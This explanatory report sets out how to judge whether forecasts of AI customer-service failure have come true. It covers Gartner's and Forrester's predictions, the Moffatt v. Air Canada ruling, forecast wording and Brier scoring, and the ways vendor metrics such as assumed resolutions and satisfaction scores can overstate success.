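# How to judge whether a predicted failure of AI customer service has happened

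## What is being predicted, and who decides whether it came true

For decades, people in call centres did most customer service work. They answered questions about orders and accounts, corrected mistakes, paid refunds and heard complaints, while recorded phone menus and simple website chatbots handled a small part. Companies now give a growing share of this work to AI systems built on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and some expect to need far fewer staff. Critics and several of the industry's own advisers expect this to cause problems. In this report, a *failure forecast* is a prediction that automating customer service will cause a stated harm or force the company to reverse course.

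It is hard to tell whether a predicted failure of AI customer service has happened, partly because forecasters predict quite different things and partly because the people who judge the forecasts see different evidence.

### What companies have automated

Early service chatbots mostly answered questions. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) describes how newer systems also change the company's records by issuing refunds, cancelling orders, exchanging goods and altering bookings. This makes mistakes more serious. Suppose a customer asks for an exchange if the item is in stock and a refund otherwise. A chatbot that misreads the request gives a bad answer, which the customer may notice and ignore, but a system with access to the order database sends the wrong item.

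AI agents can now do the same things over the phone. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells call-centre software called Amazon Connect. AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025) describes a voice agent that greets a caller by name, asks clarifying questions, looks up an order and processes the refund. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that AWS announced three more capabilities on 30 November 2026.

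How much customer service work has moved to AI depends heavily on where one looks. The July issue of AWS's *Amazon Connect Family Monthly Newsletter* (2026) reports that Siemens handles 90% of calls autonomously. Yet when the research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March, only 7% had used a company chatbot or digital assistant in their most recent service contact. These figures are compatible because the first is a supplier's figure for one client's phone lines, while the second covers customers of many companies, whatever channel they chose. In other cases, the AI assists a human adviser and the customer never uses it. At L'Oréal, an adviser who once clicked through about 15 screens to issue a discount code now types a prompt, and PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026) reports the resulting reduction in handling time. Most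 failure forecasts concern systems that deal with customers directly.

A contact joins a human agent's queue when the customer asks for a person or the system cannot settle the problem. Gartner advises companies to make the route to a human visible and to pass along whatever the customer has already explained; 87% of its respondents called access to a human essential. A California law, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), makes part of this advice mandatory for businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When a customer asks for a person during business hours, the business must make a good-faith effort to provide one within 15 minutes, or else offer an appointment within one business day. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and software suppliers are already adjusting. Zendesk, for example, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, according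 to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

### Six kinds of failure forecast

Public argument tends to run these together under "AI customer service will fail". They are separate claims:

- Wrong answers will cost customers money. This has already happened to a passenger named Jake Moffatt, whose case the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records. The airline's chatbot indicated that Moffatt could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying the ticket. The airline's actual policy ruled out claims after travel, and it refused the refund. There is also a far graver version of this forecast. Fisher (2024), in *Gartner Warns that GenAI “Will Directly Lead to the Death of a Customer”*, reported Gartner's prediction that by 2027 bad information from a company's chatbot would kill someone.

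- Service will get worse. The research firm Forrester (2025) predicted that in 2026 a third of companies would "harm experiences with frustrating AI self-service".

- Customers will leave. Forrester expected the same frustration to damage both the winning and the keeping of customers.

- Companies will face legal liability. Another of Forrester's predictions for 2026 was a 20% surge in US consumer class actions, driven by AI-related privacy breaches.

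- Companies will lose the human capacity they turn out to need. In January Gartner (2026) warned that firms which fail to keep enough agents could leave customers waiting a long time to speak to anyone.

- Companies will have to rehire. In February Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed staff cuts to AI would take people on again for similar work, under different job titles.

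Any of these predictions can come true without the others. Moffatt's case confirmed that a wrong answer can cost a customer money and that the company can be liable for it. The damages were C$650.88, and nothing in the case suggests that Air Canada lost many passengers or hired anyone. Worse service may not drive customers away if they are tied to a contract or the competitors are no better. In Gartner's survey, only 27% of customers would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, but someone who gives up on the chatbot may phone instead and stay a customer.

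Rehiring does not by itself show that the AI failed, though it is the claim people most readily treat as proof. Gartner expects that laws guaranteeing access to a human will raise the volume of contacts handled by people by 30% by 2028, and that companies may have to rehire to cope. A retailer that adds agents in 2027 to meet California's 15-minute requirement could have a chatbot that works well. Gartner also forecasts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each problem it resolves, which is more than many offshore agents cost. A company might then go back to people because they had become cheaper than the AI.

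Two forecasts that sound alike can count the same organisation differently. In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that half of the organisations expecting to cut their service workforce significantly would abandon those plans by 2027. An organisation that drops its plan before cutting anyone counts towards that forecast but falls outside the 2026 one, because it has nobody to rehire. The 2026 forecast may apply to few organisations, since only 20% of the 321 service leaders Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had reduced agent numbers because of AI.

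### Realised and potential harm

Forecasts also differ in whether they predict harm or only the danger of it. The most widely shared vocabulary for this distinction comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out its definitions. An *AI incident* is an event, circumstance or series of events in which developing or using an AI system, or its malfunction, "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four classes of harm:

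- injury or harm to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An *AI hazard* is defined like an incident, except that the event "could plausibly lead to" such a harm rather than having caused it. Near misses count as hazards.

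Moffatt's loss qualifies as an incident because the OECD definitions count financial harm as harm to property. If another passenger had received the same answer but checked the airline's policy page and not bought the ticket, that would have been a hazard. Forty minutes in a chatbot loop is hard to place in any of the four classes of harm unless it costs the customer money or affects their health. A forecast of worse service could therefore come true on a large scale and barely appear in a register of AI incidents. Financial and reputational harm to organisations also counts, so a company whose chatbot drives away customers has itself been harmed. Rehiring isn't a listed harm, though its cost might be. Under the definitions, a run of small incidents can add up to a serious one, which matters in customer service because each loss may be a few hundred dollars.

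Confusing what could happen with what will happen leads to wrong verdicts in both directions. A demonstration that a chatbot *could* be talked into an improper refund does not fulfil a forecast that customers or companies *will* lose money, and a year without losses does not refute a claim about risk. In March, Gartner (2026) wrote that companies attempting rapid staff cuts "risk operational disruption, degraded customer experience and expensive rollbacks". This may be sound advice, but it describes potential harm, so one company's results cannot show whether it is true or false. A company that cut staff quickly and prospered would not prove it wrong.

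### Four possible verdicts

Judging a forecast requires its *judging criteria*, the written terms for deciding whether it came true, and its *deadline*, the date by which the event must have happened. (Forecasters usually say "resolution criteria", but in customer service "resolution" also means solving a customer's problem.) There are then four possible verdicts.

The predicted failure may already have happened. A forecast that a tribunal would hold a company liable for its chatbot's mistake came true on 14 February 2024, with the Moffatt decision.

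A forecast with a deadline fails if the event hasn't happened by then. Forrester's *Predictions 2026*, for example, predicts that at least three major brands will each see calls spike a hundredfold in a single day, as AI agents built by consumers flood their lines. If only two brands have had such a spike by the end of the year, the forecast has failed. But this may be hard to check, because companies don't routinely publish their daily call volumes.

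A forecast is *open* if its deadline has not passed and nobody has yet seen the event it predicts. Gartner's rehiring forecast was open in early December 2026. Its deadline depends on whether "by 2027" means before that year begins or before it ends. Supporters and critics of automation both tend to judge open forecasts too early. Supporters point to the absence of disaster so far, and critics point to the first company that rehires.

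Finally, a prediction may be worded too vaguely to judge. Forrester's prediction that a third of companies would harm customers' experiences has a clear number and a clear deadline, the end of 2026. But it doesn't specify a third of which companies, or how much frustration amounts to harm, so careful readers could reasonably disagree about whether it came true.

### Who does the judging

Several kinds of observer judge whether these forecasts came true, and none has the final say. Each sees only part of the evidence and usually has a stake in the answer, so they can reach opposite conclusions about the same company's record, as they have with the Swedish payments firm Klarna.

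The company itself has the most information about how its AI customer service performs. It holds the transcripts, refund records and staffing figures, and it can check whether a customer came back with the same problem. It also chooses what to publish, usually an aggregate metric, which is one number that sums or averages over many contacts, like L'Oréal's 64%. The company wants its savings to look real and its brand to look unharmed, and a supplier such as AWS wants the next client. Businesses have defended this interest openly. While the California legislature was considering the state's law, CalChamber (2026), the state's chamber of commerce, led a coalition that asked lawmakers to let AI assistants address customers' concerns before a human had to step in.

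Investors rely on what the company discloses, which can mislead them. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) is an order from the US securities regulator about a firm that sold AI order-taking for drive-through restaurants. In January 2023 Presto told investors that its system had consistently achieved "non-intervention" rates above 95%. Investors could reasonably take this to mean that the AI completed nearly every order alone, but the rate counted orders that restaurant staff had not touched. On the version that ran on Presto's own technology, workers at off-site locations, including in the Philippines and India, entered every order. Executives knew this, and one objected internally that the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Shareholders are also awkward judges because they gain when the answer is "success".

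Journalists can find customers and former employees whom a company would not put forward, but they depend on what reaches them, and failures make better stories than correctly handled refunds. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) draws on a poll of 1,001 US adults. Its headline says customers are leaving, but the poll measured people's attitudes and what they would be willing to do, so it shows that companies might lose customers, not how many have left. Parloa, which sponsored the poll, sells AI service agents and so has reasons to publicise how much people dislike the existing ones. The OECD's (2026) incident monitor is a more formal record, but it collects cases from mainstream media, so a harm that no newspaper reports is unlikely to appear there.

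Analysts at firms like Gartner and Forrester can survey hundreds of managers or thousands of customers, a breadth that no single company or reporter has. They also sell advice to the same managers, and Gartner's rehiring forecast ends by directing clients to a report on workforce-reduction strategy. This commercial interest doesn't make the forecast wrong, but it rewards predictions striking enough to be widely repeated, and the firm that made the forecast is often the only one with the data to check it. Academic researchers have less of a commercial interest, but they seldom track results for long. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 84 papers that evaluate AI agents of all kinds. Of these, 83% used technical measures such as accuracy, and only 5% included any measurement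 over time.

Unions hear from the agents who take over when a chatbot can't resolve a problem, and who notice early when too few colleagues remain. Their members' jobs also depend on whether the AI is judged to have failed. The Communications Workers of America's District 9 sponsored the California bill, according to SMDP, a local newspaper. A union's account of overloaded staff may well be accurate, but the union would have reason to press for human agents even if the AI performed well.

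Courts and tribunals have no stake in whether automation is profitable, but they see only what the parties file about one dispute. In the Moffatt case, Air Canada offered no information about the nature of its chatbot and did not supply the contract terms it relied on, so the Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled without either. The case did not require the tribunal to ask how many other passengers had received the same answer. The ruling also came late, a year after an Air Canada representative conceded the chatbot's "misleading words" in an email to Moffatt. If Moffatt had not persisted over a few hundred dollars, there would be no public finding.

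Regulators can demand information that companies keep private. The SEC's order quotes Presto's internal messages, and Presto explained its reliance on human workers in detail only after learning of the investigation. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. But regulators investigate breaches of their own rules, and they have an interest in cases that show those rules working. The SEC examined whether Presto had misled investors, not whether drivers got the right food. Under AB 1609, only public prosecutors can sue, for penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. A customer who waits an hour for a human in 2027 therefore can't sue under that law, and the wait will enter the legal record only if a prosecutor pursues it.

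## Wording a prediction of harm so that it can be checked

People with the same evidence can disagree about whether a forecast came true if its wording is ambiguous. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. According to Rethink Priorities' *types of specification problems in forecasting*, it was unclear near the deadline what counted as a restaurant or as selling something regularly, and an arbiter had to settle the matter.

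Forecasters use a "clairvoyance test" to catch unclear wording early. In the version in *Question writing and submission guidelines*, which the popular forecasting website Metaculus gives its contributors, the test is whether someone who could see the future would be able to say definitively that the event had happened. The prediction that AI will ruin a bank's customer service fails this test, because someone who could watch every future call would still need to know what "ruin" means.

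### What the criteria need to specify

Suppose a critic predicts that AI will make customers wait longer for a human. To check this, a judge needs to know the event, the population, the threshold, the comparison, the deadline, the data source and who has the final say.

A critic who predicts longer waits has to say when a wait starts and which customers count. If a customer spends 20 minutes with a chatbot and then two in the queue for a human, the wait is 22 minutes when measured from the start of the chat but only two when measured from joining the queue. If the critic counts only customers who reach a human, the average leaves out those who give up, and a worse service can appear to have shorter waits.

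Without a threshold, an increase of four seconds would fulfil the forecast. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) use more precise wording in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, where one example is whether US measles cases reported by the Centers for Disease Control would reach at least 2,000 in 2025. The words "at least" make clear that exactly 2,000 cases would be enough.

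A critic who predicts longer waits also has to say what those waits will be compared with. Airline customers wait longer during a snowstorm whether a person or the AI answers them, so a fair comparison would be with similar customers in the same week whose requests did not go through the AI. In January, Gartner (2026) predicted that 10% of Fortune 500 firms would double their customer service spending by 2030. The announcement specifies which companies the prediction covers, but it gives no starting year for the doubling, and companies rarely publish what they spend on customer service.

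A prediction of harm with no deadline can never be proved wrong, because the harm could still happen later. In its checklist for moderators, Metaculus asks for absolute dates because readers may struggle years later to interpret a phrase like "in the next 100 years".

Even a well-worded prediction can be impossible to check if the data are unavailable. An expert checked 100 of the questions that Bosse and colleagues had generated with AI, and three had to be cancelled for this reason, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. Bosse and colleagues put the historical cancellation rate at Metaculus at about 8%. They also found it hard to establish that an obscure event had *not* happened. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, but a company can restore 40 call-centre jobs without any press coverage. The criteria should therefore specify what the judge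 concludes when nobody finds evidence either way.

Finally, someone other than the forecaster should decide whether the predicted harm happened, and should be allowed to give no verdict. *CruxBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems discover information, requires its automated judge to decline to answer if the evidence is indirect, does not exactly match the criteria or conflicts in a way the judge cannot settle.

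### Gartner's rehiring forecast

Gartner's rehiring forecast is much less precise than it looks. Gartner expects that by 2027 half of the companies that "attributed headcount reduction to AI" will hire again for "similar functions", but with new job titles.

It is unclear which companies count. The word "attributed" covers companies that said they cut staff because of AI, whereas Gartner's headline, "Companies That Cut Customer Service Staff Due to AI", covers those that actually cut staff for that reason. Kathy Ross, a Gartner analyst, said in the same announcement that most of the recent workforce reductions were partly due to broader economic conditions. If a retailer lost sales, dismissed 300 agents and told investors that AI had made them unnecessary, it would count as having "attributed" its cuts to AI. A retailer that replaced 300 agents with AI but called this a restructuring would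 not. Metaculus advises against criteria that depend on someone using particular words, because people under pressure choose vaguer ones. Companies that fear bad publicity could stop mentioning AI.

It is also unclear what counts as a cut. In a survey that Gartner (2026) published in April, 63% of service leaders were gradually shrinking their frontline staff by not replacing people who left, while 31% had made or planned layoffs. Counting the gradual reductions as cuts could make the group much larger.

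The phrase "similar functions" raises the same kind of difficulty. Gartner (2025) reports that some service departments now employ conversational AI designers. A former agent hired to write a chatbot's answers uses much of the same knowledge but no longer talks to customers, whereas a "client experience specialist" who handles complaints all day is doing the old job. One workable rule would be to count anyone who spends at least half of their working hours answering customers.

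Gartner also set no minimum number of rehires, so a company that cut 1,000 people and took back five would count as much as one that took back everyone. Gartner (2026) avoided this problem in a newer forecast in October, which predicted that 30% of employees who were terminated and replaced by AI would be rehired by 2029. Five out of 1,000 would be only 0.5%. But the headline includes the condition "if Organizations Don't Overhaul Workforce Planning", so if few employees return, Gartner could say that organisations had overhauled their planning.

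A rehire under a new job title would be difficult to find from outside the company. Someone searching job advertisements for "customer service agent" would miss one for a "client experience specialist", and the advertisement might not show how similar the work was. An auditor with access to the company could compare duties and call logs before and after the cut, but would still have to distinguish a reversal from ordinary turnover, since call centres regularly replace people who leave. If a company cuts its agents from 1,000 to 700 and then replaces 50 who resign, it has hired people for similar work without restoring any of the 300 jobs.

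Taken literally, the condition about job titles also excludes the clearest reversal, in which a company rehires its old agents into their old jobs. Gartner's headline has no such condition. Ross also left it out when restating the forecast in a November interview, published in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026). Metaculus's moderators check for this kind of mismatch, where a headline is stronger or weaker than the criteria beneath it.

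"By 2027" could mean by the start or the end of that year, so a company that rehires in March 2027 would meet only the later deadline. In the interview, Ross cited early signs of rehiring as support for the forecast, including leaders' plans to rehire within 18 months. A plan to rehire doesn't count as rehiring, and 18 months from publication is May 2028, after both deadlines.

In its announcement, Gartner gave no probability and didn't say who would judge the prediction. Gartner will probably judge it itself, and it sells advice to the managers concerned. An outsider could judge this version: by 31 December 2027, at least half of the companies that publicly cited AI as a reason for cutting customer service jobs in 2025 will have restored at least a tenth of those jobs, under any job title. The companies and the size of each cut should be listed now, before anyone knows which companies will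 rehire.

### The forecast about abandoned plans

Gartner's other forecast is about companies that abandon plans for large cuts, and its wording has changed. In June 2025, Gartner wrote of organisations that "expected to significantly reduce their customer service workforce", without giving a reason for the reduction in that sentence. In September, Gartner (2025) added "due to AI". By December, Gartner was describing organisations "anticipating major AI-driven workforce cuts". A company that planned in early 2025 to close a call centre because of falling sales fits only the June wording. "Abandon" is also ambiguous, since a company might postpone or halve a cut instead of cancelling it.

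The table shows how four imaginary companies, each planning to replace 400 of its 1,000 agents with AI, would affect the two forecasts.

| What the company does | Rehiring forecast | Abandoned-plans forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the plan before cutting anyone | Not counted | Supports it |
| Cuts 400 and credits AI, then hires 80 "client specialists" to take the same calls | Supports it | Counts against it |
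| Cuts 200 and credits AI, cancels the other 200 and rehires nobody | Counts against it | Supports it, if a half-finished plan counts as abandoned |
| Cuts 400, credits AI and rehires nobody | Counts against it | Counts against it |

The totals can also differ. If 60 of 100 such companies drop their plans before cutting anyone, the abandoned-plans forecast is correct. If only eight of the remaining 40 then rehire, the rate is 20% and the rehiring forecast is wrong. Both results would be bad news for a supplier promising call centres without people, but only the low rate of rehiring would suggest that the companies that went ahead were satisfied.

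Gartner made a more checkable forecast in September 2025, when it predicted that none of the Fortune 500 would have fully eliminated human customer service by 2028. The Fortune 500 is a published list, and a single counterexample would refute the claim. But the forecast is very safe, because it would still be right if a company replaced 95% of its agents. A manager would therefore learn little from its success about how far automation can go.

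### Turning "this will backfire" into three forecasts

Imagine a retailer that replaces 400 of its 1,000 agents with an AI system by June 2027. A critic writes that "this will backfire". The critic might mean that service will deteriorate, that customers will lose money or that the company will need its people back. These call for separate forecasts:

1. Repeat contacts: between 1 October and 31 December 2027, the share of customers who come back about the same refund within 14 days will be at least five percentage points higher when the AI handled the request than when a human did. The retailer sends a random tenth of refund requests to humans for comparison, and an outside auditor checks its contact records. Probability: 60%.

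2. A ruling: between 1 July 2027 and 31 December 2028, a court, tribunal or regulator will publish a decision ordering the retailer to compensate a customer for false information from its AI. Anyone can check the published decisions, and a lawyer chosen in advance settles doubtful cases. Probability: 10%.

3. Staffing: in December 2028, the retailer will have at least 20% more staff answering customers, for every 10,000 contacts, than in December 2027. The auditor counts full-time equivalents, so two half-time jobs make one, and includes contractors whatever their titles. Probability: 30%.

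The staffing forecast compares one December with another because retailers are busy before Christmas. It divides staffing by the number of contacts so that growing sales don't look like a reversal. If the retailer refuses to share its records, the repeat-contact and staffing forecasts are void and don't count in the critic's favor.

The probabilities are invented, but a critic choosing real ones could start from how often forecast events happen. Bosse and colleagues report that about 30% of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions end in "yes". The figure is a rough guide, since it depends on which questions people choose to ask, but it is a reason not to treat every plausible failure as likely.

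### Scoring the probabilities

Probabilities make it possible to measure how wrong a forecaster was. The usual measure is the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no forecast is

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Zero is the best possible score and 1 the worst. Suppose repeat contacts do rise by five points, but there is no ruling and the retailer does not restore its staff. The critic's repeat-contact forecast then scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. The next table compares the critic with three people who gave the same probability to everything.

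| Forecaster | Repeat contacts (happened) | Ruling (did not) | Staffing (did not) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic: 60%, 10%, 30% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Certain of failure: 100% each | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Certain of success: 0% each | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Undecided: 50% each | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both people who were certain scored worse than the person who said 50% every time. The psychologist Tetlock (2015) explains in *Edge Master Class 2015* that he used Brier scores in his forecasting tournaments because they reward people for reporting what they really believe. Someone who thinks an event is 60% likely and says so has an expected score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Exaggerating to 90% to attract attention raises the expected score to 0.33, which is worse.

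One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If events of some kind happen 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 70% will have an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who always says 60% will average 0.22. Luck easily hides a gap this small until there are many outcomes to compare, as Bosse and colleagues point out. Three forecasts about one retailer are far too few, especially since the same faulty system could make all three come true. Gartner's rehiring forecast can't receive a meaningful Brier score, because readers don't know whether "will" meant 55% or 95%.

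### Harms that are hard to count

A drawback of strict criteria is that they favour harms that are easy to count, such as a tribunal's award. It is much harder to count customers who stop trusting a company, or to measure what a call centre loses when its most experienced agents leave. Tetlock acknowledges that some critics compare forecasting tournaments to a drunk man looking for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. He accepts that there is a trade-off between rigour and relevance, since the questions that experts can settle cleanly tend to be about small things.

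Tetlock suggests naming several small indicators in advance that bear on the large question. When a participant in the class objected that a series of such events need not establish the larger conclusion, Tetlock agreed, but said that they could still support one side of the debate. How much weight each indicator should carry depends on how much more likely the event is if the critic is right than if the critic is wrong.

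Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50% chance that automation is harming the retailer's service. The manager expects the rise in repeat contacts with 80% probability if it is, and 40% if it isn't. Seeing the rise should increase the manager's estimate of harm to 67%, and not seeing it should reduce the estimate to 25%. A ruling against the retailer might have a 12% chance if service is suffering and 8% otherwise. Such a ruling would increase the estimate from 50% to 60%, but its absence would reduce it only to 49%. The ruling is the poorer indicator here, though a newspaper would be far more likely to report it.

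*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to find informative indicators of whether AI will cause human extinction. The researchers interviewed 24 experts and skilled forecasters about which earlier events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how far it would shift their views. Among the questions due by 2030 that the researchers compared, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. This gives some support to Tetlock's answer, but only eight people made the estimates, and the researchers describe the process as labour-intensive. A company could use a simpler version by asking a few critics and supporters of its AI system what would change their minds.

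McCaslin and colleagues also show how to define a broad harm by listing several thresholds, any one of which is enough. Their question about AI systems depriving people of ordinary freedoms has five thresholds, including preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. A critic could similarly define "worse service" by setting thresholds for repeat contacts, waiting times and complaints. But a longer list makes the prediction easier to fulfil. If five independent thresholds each have a 10% chance of being met, the chance of meeting at least one is 41%, so the critic has to give a probability for the whole list.

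For harms that can't be counted, Tetlock suggests forecasting the verdict of an expert panel. The retailer could give independent reviewers 300 randomly chosen conversations without saying which ones the AI handled. The critic could predict whether the reviewers will rate the AI's conversations as less helpful than the others. The reviewers would use their own judgement of what "helpful" means, but the critic could no longer change the definition after seeing the result.

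## What the success metrics count and what they leave out

Few companies will pay reviewers to read 300 conversations. Most public claims that AI customer service works rely instead on the counts and averages that contact-centre software already produces. Anyone using these numbers to judge a failure forecast needs to know how the company calculated each one and which unhappy customers could be missing from it.

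### How companies calculate the metrics

| Metric | Calculation | What can improve it without helping customers |
|---|---|---|
| Chats handled | Number of conversations the AI took part in | Customers having to start again |
| Full-time equivalents | Chats handled × minutes a human would need for each ÷ minutes one full-time agent works | Assuming too many minutes per chat |
| Average handling time | Total minutes spent on contacts ÷ number of contacts | Ending conversations early |
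| Containment rate | Contacts that end without a human ÷ all contacts the AI took | Hiding the route to a human |
| Resolution rate | Contacts the company counts as solved ÷ all contacts the AI took | Treating silence as success |
| Satisfaction score | Good ratings ÷ all ratings received | Unhappy customers ignoring the survey |
| Repeat-contact rate (lower is better) | Customers who return about the same problem within a set time ÷ all customers who made contact | Choosing a short time |
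| Money saved | Estimated cost without the AI − actual cost with it | Overestimating the cost without the AI |

The number of chats handled is a plain count, but companies often convert it into full-time equivalents, which requires guessing how long a human would have taken. Suppose an AI system handles 100,000 chats a month and a human would have needed six minutes for each. That is 10,000 hours of work, or the work of 80 full-time agents if each spends 125 hours a month with customers. If a human would have needed only three minutes per chat, the figure falls to 40. It falls further if some customers only asked because the chatbot was there. The figure also doesn't measure how many employees left. Klarna claimed in 2024 that its assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, but that was not a claim to have dismissed 700 people.

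Estimates of money saved depend on a similar guess. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *AI's next act*, a commentary for Fortune, credit the AI agents at the software company Salesforce with 3 million support conversations in just over a year and annualised savings of $100 million. They also report that the support caseload fell by 8% year over year, or more than 170,000 cases. That is roughly one case fewer for every 18 conversations, so most conversations probably didn't replace a case that staff would have handled. Dividing the savings by the fall in cases gives nearly $590 per case, which suggests that Salesforce also counted cases it thinks would have arrived as its customer base grew. This may be reasonable, since the customer base did grow, but Ferrazzi and Smith don't explain the calculation, and Salesforce sells the same AI agents to other companies.

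### When a problem counts as resolved

The software company Intercom sells an AI agent called Fin and charges 99 cents for each conversation it resolves. In *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Sher explains that Intercom considers a resolution "confirmed" if the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", and "assumed" if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. According to Fin's pricing page, 24 hours of silence is enough to count as a resolution.

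A customer who gives up without saying anything therefore counts as a success. When asked directly, Sher confirms that if a frustrated customer leaves after getting an answer, Intercom records an assumed resolution and bills for it.

Intercom has some safeguards. If Fin's last message was a clarifying question, the customer's silence counts as abandonment. Fin hands the conversation to a human, free of charge, when it detects frustration. Intercom also cancels the resolution if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, though this rule would miss a customer who phones instead. But some businesses have Fin collect information before it passes a customer to a person. Sher says that if the customer asks for a person and then stops replying during this step, Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved.

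People easily lose track of such details when they repeat the definition. The payments company Stripe writes in *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* that Intercom charges "only when a customer confirms" that the answer worked, which leaves out assumed resolutions. Intercom also wrongly told customers at an event that a conversation wouldn't count as a Fin resolution if a human colleague replied after Fin. Staff corrected this after a customer using the name bosbeest complained in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum.

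Intercom's own buyer's guide, *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, criticises containment rates because they mix satisfied customers with those who gave up. The same objection applies to assumed resolutions. The guide reports that Fin resolves 76% of conversations on average across 12,000 businesses, but doesn't separate confirmed from assumed resolutions. If customers had confirmed a resolution in only 20% of conversations, and the other 56% were assumed, Fin could have solved the problem in anywhere from about 20% to 76% of conversations.

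A rival supplier, Zendesk, adds a check. It waits 72 hours for the customer to follow up, then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the AI met the request. Zendesk calls a conversation that passes a "verified resolution" and one that fails a "contained resolution".

Until May 2026, Zendesk's automated resolution rate counted only verified resolutions. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains that the rate now includes contained ones too. If 400 of 1,000 conversations are verified resolutions, 200 are contained, 300 go to a human and 100 are only small talk, the old formula gives a rate of 40% and the new one 60%, although no customer has received better service. Zendesk warned its clients that the rate might rise, shows them both kinds of resolution and still bills only for verified ones. It is also recalculating up to two years of past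 data so that clients can compare periods on their own dashboards using the same formula. But someone who compares a press release from April 2026 with one from October could easily mistake the change in formula for an improvement in the chatbot.

### Easy contacts go to the AI

Companies tend to give AI the simpler requests. Salesforce's agents answer common questions and pass on those that need judgement. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Alibaba's AI received only standardised chats. This division of work is sensible, but it makes the AI's average score hard to compare with the human average.

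Suppose humans satisfy 90% of customers in easy chats and 70% in hard ones, while the AI satisfies 85% and 50%. The humans are better at both. But 90% of the AI's chats are easy, compared with half of the humans' chats.

| | Satisfied in easy chats | Satisfied in hard chats | Share of chats that are easy | Overall satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 85% | 50% | 90% | 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 50% = 81.5% |
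| Humans | 90% | 70% | 50% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80% |

The AI has the higher overall score although it is worse at both kinds of chat, a reversal called Simpson's paradox. A fairer comparison gives both the same mix of chats. The humans would have scored 88% with the AI's mix, and the AI would have scored 67.5% with the humans' mix.

The service as a whole could also be getting worse while both scores look respectable. If the AI and the humans each take half of the chats, then 70% of all chats are easy and overall satisfaction is 80.75%. If humans had handled every chat to the same standard, it would have been 84%. A manager who only compares the AI's score with the humans' would miss this loss.

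Critics of automation can make the opposite mistake. Suppose half of a team's chats are easy and take four minutes each, and the other half are hard and take 12, so the average is eight. If the AI takes over all the easy chats, the team's average handling time rises to 12 minutes, which makes the humans look 50% slower even though none of them has slowed down. With the rates in the example above, their satisfaction score would also fall from 80% to 70%.

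Reporting easy and hard chats separately helps only if the company sorts them before the AI tries to answer. If it labels a chat "hard" because the AI failed and passed it to a human, the AI's failures end up in the humans' results.

### Customers missing from the numbers

A satisfaction score includes only the customers who answer the survey. Fin's guide gives typical response rates of about 2–8% of conversations, while Wang and colleagues report that customers rated 17% of the chats in their data. Suppose a company serves 10,000 customers, 500 answer the survey, and 400 of those are satisfied. The company can report a score of 80%, but the true share of satisfied customers could be anywhere from 4% to 99%, depending on what the other 9,500 thought.

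Neither extreme is likely, but even modest differences in response rates can make the score badly wrong. Suppose 60% of customers are satisfied, and 8% of them answer the survey but only 3% of the others do. The score would again be 80%. If angry customers were more likely to answer, the score would be too low. The error could also differ between the AI and the human agents, because a customer who gives up on a chatbot and closes the window may never see the survey.

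Intercom offers an AI-generated score for every conversation to get around low survey response rates. The score covers customers who ignore surveys, but it substitutes the supplier's estimate for their opinion. Fin's own guide warns of a conflict of interest when a supplier's AI grades the supplier's work.

Customers who leave in the middle of a chat are also hard to count. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) studies customers who stop replying without telling the system they have left. The company then can't easily tell whether these customers got what they needed.

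A phone system at least records when someone hangs up. But each person who hangs up shortens the queue for everyone behind them, which improves the average wait. *Graph-based Modeling and Simulation of Emergency Services Communication Systems* (2024) cites a result for a heavily loaded call centre in which the average time to answer fell from 8.8 seconds to 3.7 when 3.1% of callers hung up. A chatbot could shorten the phone queue in the same way if some of the people who wanted a human gave up while using it.

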